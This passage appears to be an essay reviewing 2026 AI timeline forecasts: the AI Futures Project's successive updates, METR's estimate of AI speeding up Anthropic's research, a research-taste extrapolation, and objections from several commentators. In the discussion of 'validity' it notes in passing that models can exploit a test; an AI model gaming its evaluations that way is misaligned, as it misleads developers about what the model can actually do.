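The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its estimates both earlier and later. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it.

The next change instead moved the estimates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers.

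In his revision, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or nearly nine months at the old rate. The faster rate saves another 1.5 months on each remaining doubling, or 15 months if ten remain. The group's model is more complicated, partly because it allows doublings to get faster over time.

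In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Greenblatt first placed his views between those of the two men, then looked at his numbers more closely and decided he was near Lifland. Changes of a few months in such forecasts may mean very little.

By August the group had a simpler method that works much like the buffer model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, took the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, subtracted 1, and assumed that the result would grow by steady doublings. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder:

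- doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.2
- time needed = 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

The estimate of the time left depends heavily on the starting value. Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of about 4, which would leave 13 months. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, which would leave 45 months. Coding is one of the easiest skills to measure, so estimates for research taste must be at least as uncertain.

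In November the group changed its forecast again, this time for a superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all six contributors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if companies didn't deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

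Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Using its rounded figure of a doubling, they calculated that AI progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the group's August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

### What the research-taste extrapolation assumes

The group used several methods to date a superhuman AI researcher:

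| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

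These methods rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if their data were independent. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their speed-up, or its index overstates recent progress, correcting the error would shift several of the dates in the same direction.

The research-taste method matters most for hard-to-verify skills. It measures an AI's taste by its position among human researchers, in standard deviations, and assumes that taste rises linearly at the recent pace of AI progress. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the method adds 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. At 1.9 times that pace, taste would rise by 5.7 standard deviations in a calendar year.

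Suppose AI's taste in September 2026 was 2 standard deviations below that of a median researcher, and a superhuman researcher needs to be 3 above. The 5 standard deviations between them would take about ten and a half months, until July 2027. The endpoints are invented, but they show how much depends on METR's figure:

- At the original pace, the climb would last until May 2028.
- At 1.3 times that pace, which METR considers possible, it would last until about the end of 2027.
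- At 3 times that pace, which METR also considers possible, it would end around the end of March 2027.

The full model gives an earlier date partly because it usually starts from a higher level of taste. In its median run, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Claude Fable 5's score of 60% on TASTE, although Anthropic had stronger models internally and TASTE covers only proposals for safety research.

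The larger problem is that the extrapolation assumes progress in research taste has sped up as much as progress on METR's index of well-specified tasks, so it can't be evidence that taste is keeping pace. If taste has lagged, the extrapolated date is too early.

ronbodkin estimated how much difference that could make by separating two kinds of taste. "Transfer", in the model's sense, is the share of a gain from small experiments that survives in a large training run. "Validity" is how well a better test score corresponds to something people actually want. Developers can check transfer by running the larger experiment, but validity is fuzzy because models can exploit a test and real applications take time to evaluate.

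In the model, if transfer and validity both grow by 3 standard deviations per year of progress, AI that matches top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027. Lowering the growth of validity to 0.5 moves the date to February 2029. Slower growth in this one hard-to-verify skill thus lengthens the wait from November 2026 by 20 months, from about 7 to about 27. The 0.5 is an assumption, so this is more a test of the model's sensitivity than a forecast, but it shows why measuring judgment separately is worthwhile.

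### Reasons to move less

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are reading too much into METR's findings, which Tadepalli had earlier largely endorsed. His most relevant objection here is that METR studied progress towards automating AI research. People who expect a longer wait often argue that AI will still need data from other fields before it can outperform experts there, and METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds about that. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it closely.

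He also thinks extra computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but training uses only part of a company's computing power. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more machines for experiments. He calculates that if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI. AI would then account for less of the acceleration than the 80% METR guessed. Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would settle this.

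His third argument concerns the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. By Greenblatt's formula, making researchers seven times as fast is worth as much as having about 11 times the computing power, so Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its AI models. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to have frontier models rather than GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, and that figure leaves out whatever it contributed. The survey therefore gives good reason to doubt a twelvefold speed-up, but weaker reason to believe that the total is close to 1.3.

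Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people's revisions go mostly one way. The AI Futures Project's December revision shows that its members sometimes lengthen their estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, instead attributes the rush in November to many people catching up on changes they should have made months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down.

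In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) changed his view a lot on how soon AI will automate AI research, because models were better at it and improving faster than he had realised. He changed his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. A doubling of pace so far counts against the view that labour hardly matters without more computing power, but a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

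Even without runaway acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. The 20-month buffer in the slowest of the original cases would shrink to between 7 and 10 months if this speedup applied equally to fuzzy skills, but would stay at 20 months if it applied only to checkable skills.

Forecasters could guard against one-sided revisions by deciding what a result would mean before they see it. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would predict given hypothetical test results. One question was how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. A forecaster could do the same for each sign in the table, writing down the chance of seeing it by a certain date under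 each rate of progress, then revising the estimate accordingly whether or not the sign appears.
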